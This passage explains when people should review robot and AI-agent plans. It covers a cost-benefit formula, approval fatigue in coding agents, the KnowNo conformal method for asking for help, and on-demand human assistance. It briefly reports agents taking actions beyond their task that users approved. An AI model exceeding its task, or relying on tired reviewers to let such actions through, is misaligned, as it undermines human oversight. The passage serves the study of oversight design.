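This is the earlier formula for the expected gain with its cost K written out. As before, p is the chance of a faulty plan and L is the loss it would cause. The chance that the preview shows the fault and the person flags it is d, and r is the chance that they then fix it. On the right, c is now the time the review takes, a is the chance that the person wrongly flags a sound plan, and w is the time wasted by a needless change.

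Suppose a spill takes ten minutes to clean up, so L = 600. Let d = 0.75, r = 0.8, c = 12, a = 0.25 and w = 20. These figures are illustrative, although the review time and accuracy are close to those in the headset experiment.

| Chance of a faulty plan | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net result per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 600 = 18 s | 12 + 0.95 × 0.25 × 20 = 16.75 s | Saves 1.25 s |
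| 2% | 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 600 = 7.2 s | 12 + 0.98 × 0.25 × 20 = 16.9 s | Loses 9.7 s |

The break-even point is a fault rate of about 4.7%. Automated checks lower the fault rate p by removing faulty plans before anyone sees them, so better checks weaken the case for having a person review every plan.

Even at 5%, review saves only 1.25 seconds per plan, so a person would have to review 96 plans to recover a two-minute setup. Review would take more time than it saved if the person's chance of noticing a fault fell from 75% to below 70%. The same would happen if one in 20 needless changes caused a spill, because that would add 30 seconds to w and raise the time spent per plan to about 24 seconds.

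Review is worth much more when a mistake would cause irreversible harm. Suppose the coffee would destroy the laptop, along with work that takes ten hours to redo, so L = 36,000 seconds. With a fault rate of 2%, review would save an expected 432 seconds per plan and still take only 16.9. It would save time on average even if only one plan in 1,270 were faulty. The person is also more likely to fix the problem successfully, because rejecting the plan is enough to prevent the damage.

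Some harms, such as a bad burn, can't sensibly be converted into seconds. In such cases the formula can show that review is worthwhile but not that it is enough, because a reviewer who notices 75% of faults still misses a quarter of them. A lid on the mug would also protect people from the faults the reviewer misses.

### Approval fatigue

The chance of noticing a fault probably falls as a person reviews more requests, though the calculation treats it as fixed. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that edit files and run commands on computers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. The AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identified this as a core weakness of approval prompts in their responses to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency.

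*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how AI agents handle files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A robot interface would have the same problem if it offered an "Execute Trajectory" button without showing the trajectory. We can't estimate from these reports how often approvals go wrong, because people are unlikely to report the ones that go well.

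Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than trust in the agent. If users had approved a robot's last 200 routes, its developer couldn't conclude that all 200 were good.

If people do tire in this way, asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Software scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending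 only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed rate of tiring, so it shows only what could happen.

An experiment with real users suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. They then saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but approved more of those actions than people using the other designs. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Perhaps people who have written their own rules feel they have already done the checking.

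Users may also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's data on its own agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work well for a coding agent because people can often undo its changes. With a robot, a person has to interrupt before it does damage that can't be undone, such as spilling coffee on a keyboard.

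None of this research involved people reviewing a robot's movements. People may pay more attention to an animation of a robot carrying hot coffee over their laptop than to a line of code, but they would also get used to the animation after seeing it many times.

### What pilots prefer

A survey asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred approval before execution, a veto or full automation. They strongly preferred approval, most often because it kept them in control. Many had reason to be wary of automation, as 78% said it had surprised them at some point.

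The pilots' preferences shifted towards a veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. This fits the cost condition, because a busy pilot has less time to spare for review and a mistake in a less critical task does less harm.

However, time pressure also makes people worse at reviewing. In Olson and Sarter's simulator study, pilots often missed conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially when they were rushed. A veto rule is a poor remedy because a conflict that nobody notices goes ahead without anyone having to approve it. The survey is good evidence of what pilots want, but it doesn't show which rule leads to fewer errors.

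### How KnowNo decides when to ask

If reviewing every plan is too much work, the robot could ask only when it is unsure. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for this, KnowNo, for robots whose plans come from a language model. Suppose a white mug and a blue mug are on the desk, and the person says, "Bring me my coffee."

1. The language model writes four different candidates for the next step, such as "pick up the white mug" and "pick up the blue mug". The software labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here".
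2. The software gives the options back to the language model as a multiple-choice question. Each option's score is the probability that the model assigns to its letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias based on how many words each option contains.
3. The software removes every option with a score below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks the person to choose.

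The threshold comes from a set of calibration scenes for which a person has labelled the right answer. For each scene i, the software calculates κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ), where f(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the score that the model gave to the correct option yᵢ in scene xᵢ. A high κ means that the model gave the right answer a low score. The software sorts the N values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is q̂. In a new scene x, the surviving options are

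C(x) = {y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q̂}.

With 400 calibration scenes and an accepted failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st value. Suppose that value is 0.8. The robot then keeps only options that score at least 0.2. If the model gives the white mug 0.55 and the blue mug 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person wants. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.06, it picks up the white mug without asking.

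The guarantee is that the correct option survives with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε.

This works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but a poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks for help more often. For the kitchen tasks described below, KnowNo would have needed help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L, the main model in the study.

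The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so any single set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore set the threshold slightly more strictly, to have 99% confidence that one set of 400 scenes is enough to reach 85%. They also calibrate on whole plans rather than single steps, because the chance of an error grows with every step.

### What the guarantee covers and what KnowNo achieved

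The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes. If all the calibration desks were tidy, it doesn't cover a cluttered workshop. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes versions of the mathematics that add a safety margin for differences up to a chosen size, but someone still has to estimate how different the new scenes will be. KnowNo also assumes that its text description of the scene is correct, that the person gives the right answer, and that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses.

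Ren and colleagues tested it on real robots. In one task, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen in response to ambiguous requests.

| Result | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
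| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Completed tasks with no help available | 38% | 51% |

Help made a large difference, and the robot's plans met both targets. KnowNo also asked for help less often than a simpler rule with the same rate of correct plans, which needed help in 100% of the sorting trials and 81% of the kitchen trials. Still, someone using KnowNo's sorting robot would have had to stay nearby for almost every job. This is partly because the researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. A robot given clear instructions should ask for help much less often.

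In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct step. The guarantee about the plan didn't cover these failures. Calibration also required labelling 400 scenes, which took about four hours for tasks with several steps, as long as it would take to clean up 24 ten-minute spills.

KnowNo's questions don't replace a preview, because they concern the robot's next step, not the arm's route. But the same principle could determine which plans to preview.

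Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans, 20 of them faulty, and a measure of its uncertainty flags 100 plans, including 12 of the faulty ones. With the earlier illustrative figures and L = 600, reviewing all 1,000 plans would lose about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Reviewing only the 100 flagged plans would save about 45 minutes, because 12% of those are faulty. The other eight faulty plans would run without review, which is acceptable if the result is a wet desk but not a ruined laptop.

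### KnowNo's successors

Much of the later work is about asking fewer questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports a much lower rate of unnecessary questions than KnowNo for the same target success rate. Higher targets still require more help, however. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), robots using a small language model needed help with 8.9% of decisions for a target of 90% and 15.6% for a target of 95%.

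KnowNo uses the language model as it is, but developers can also train the model to keep fewer options. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) added a penalty during training whenever a wrong option remained alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, this reduced the share of steps that needed help from 12.7% to 9.7%. In scenes unlike those used for calibration, the share fell from 11.7% to 6%, and 98% of the plans were still correct. However, the guarantee doesn't cover such scenes, so results in another unfamiliar setting might be worse.

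*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The system generates ten possible movements, predicts what the cameras would show after each, and describes those results in words. These descriptions become the multiple-choice options, along with "none of the above", and the system then rules some options out. If one movement remains, the robot performs it, and if several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later learns from what that person did.

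This comes closer to reviewing a motion, because a description could mention that the mug passes over the laptop. But the guarantee holds only if the descriptions are accurate. When a real arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, a person was involved in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when someone watched constantly and stepped in whenever they saw fit. For a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5% and 6%. These figures exclude the effort of watching, where asking selectively should save the most.

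In the newest method, the robot determines when to ask for help while it is moving. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a network to estimate how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert acts instead. To choose the threshold, they run complete tasks with many candidate values and count the failures. They keep a value only if a true failure rate at the accepted limit would be very unlikely to produce so few failures. Of the values they keep, they pick the one that requires the expert least often.

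In simulation, this method met the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. The robot completed 72% of tasks on average when it used the estimates, compared with 65.5% when it asked just as often but at random moments, so the estimates help it choose when to ask.

The robot asked for help too often, at between 14% and 66% of decision points. In the setting with the most requests, it still completed only 43% of its tasks, against a target of 40%. The expert was another trained controller, which doesn't get tired, whereas a person would have been steering the arm most of the time. The threshold for asking also needs recalibrating every time the robot adds corrections to its memory.

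### Letting the robot start and helping when it fails

Another approach is to skip the review and have a person help only when the robot gets stuck. This takes no one's time on the jobs that go well, which may be nearly all of them. It also covers failures that a preview can't show, such as a bottle slipping out of the gripper. The quicker the help, the less time a review can save. In the earlier example, if a helper could fix a failure in 90 seconds instead of 600, reviewing every plan would save time only if more than about 29% of them were faulty.

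Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested this approach with two robots, one that picked up rubbish and one that carried it away. When the first robot failed to find or grasp something, its language model could send a person a request for help. The person put on a headset, controlled the robot remotely and then described what they had done. The language model updated its plan, and the task continued. Twelve participants each had 25 minutes to clear six pieces of rubbish under three arrangements.

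| Arrangement | Average pieces cleared, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Robots work alone | 0.0 |
| Person helps when asked | 1.6 |
| Person controls the robots throughout | 2.7 |

Without help, the picking robot got stuck in loops, for example repeatedly searching for an object it had dropped without noticing. Help on request was clearly better than no help. The difference between helping on request and controlling the robots throughout could be due to chance, but twelve people are too few to show that the two are equally good. With the easier objects, help on request cleared almost as many pieces as constant control (1.0 against 1.2). With the harder ones, such as crumpled paper, it cleared 0.66 against 1.5, partly because some people tried to solve the problem with written instructions and others made the robots collide.

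The study doesn't show that helping on request is less tiring than controlling the robots throughout. Some participants said it was, but their workload ratings didn't differ reliably between the two. Everyone also practised for 30 minutes and then controlled the robots throughout before helping on request, so they had more experience by then.

More importantly, the study had no preview condition, so it can't show which approach is better. It does show that people can rescue a robot from failures that no preview would have revealed. But this works only if the robot detects the failure and a person can still fix it, which is possible with a dropped bottle but not with coffee spilled inside a laptop.

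### Matching the arrangement to the task

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose giving AI systems more freedom to act only where there is evidence that they can detect failures and recover safely, among other conditions. They note that the consequences of physical actions can't always be undone. For a robot on a desk, it also matters whether a person could see the fault in advance.

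| Task | What matters most | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Take an empty paper cup to the bin | Dropping it does no harm | Start at once and ask for help after a failure |
| Pick up crumpled paper | A failed grasp rarely shows in the plan | Start at once and ask for help after a failure |
| Fetch one of several mugs | The request is ambiguous | Ask which mug before starting |
| Carry a full mug past an open laptop | The damage is permanent and the route is visible beforehand | Preview the route and wait for approval |

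Someone might preview every trip at first, then stop once the robot's record puts its fault rate clearly below the break-even point of 4.7%. If the first 63 trips had no faults, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below that point, as long as later trips were similar and they hadn't missed any faults. If a spill would destroy the laptop and ten hours of work, the break-even point is one fault in 1,270 trips. The same confidence would then take about 3,800 trips without a fault, which is more than two years of previews at five coffees a day.
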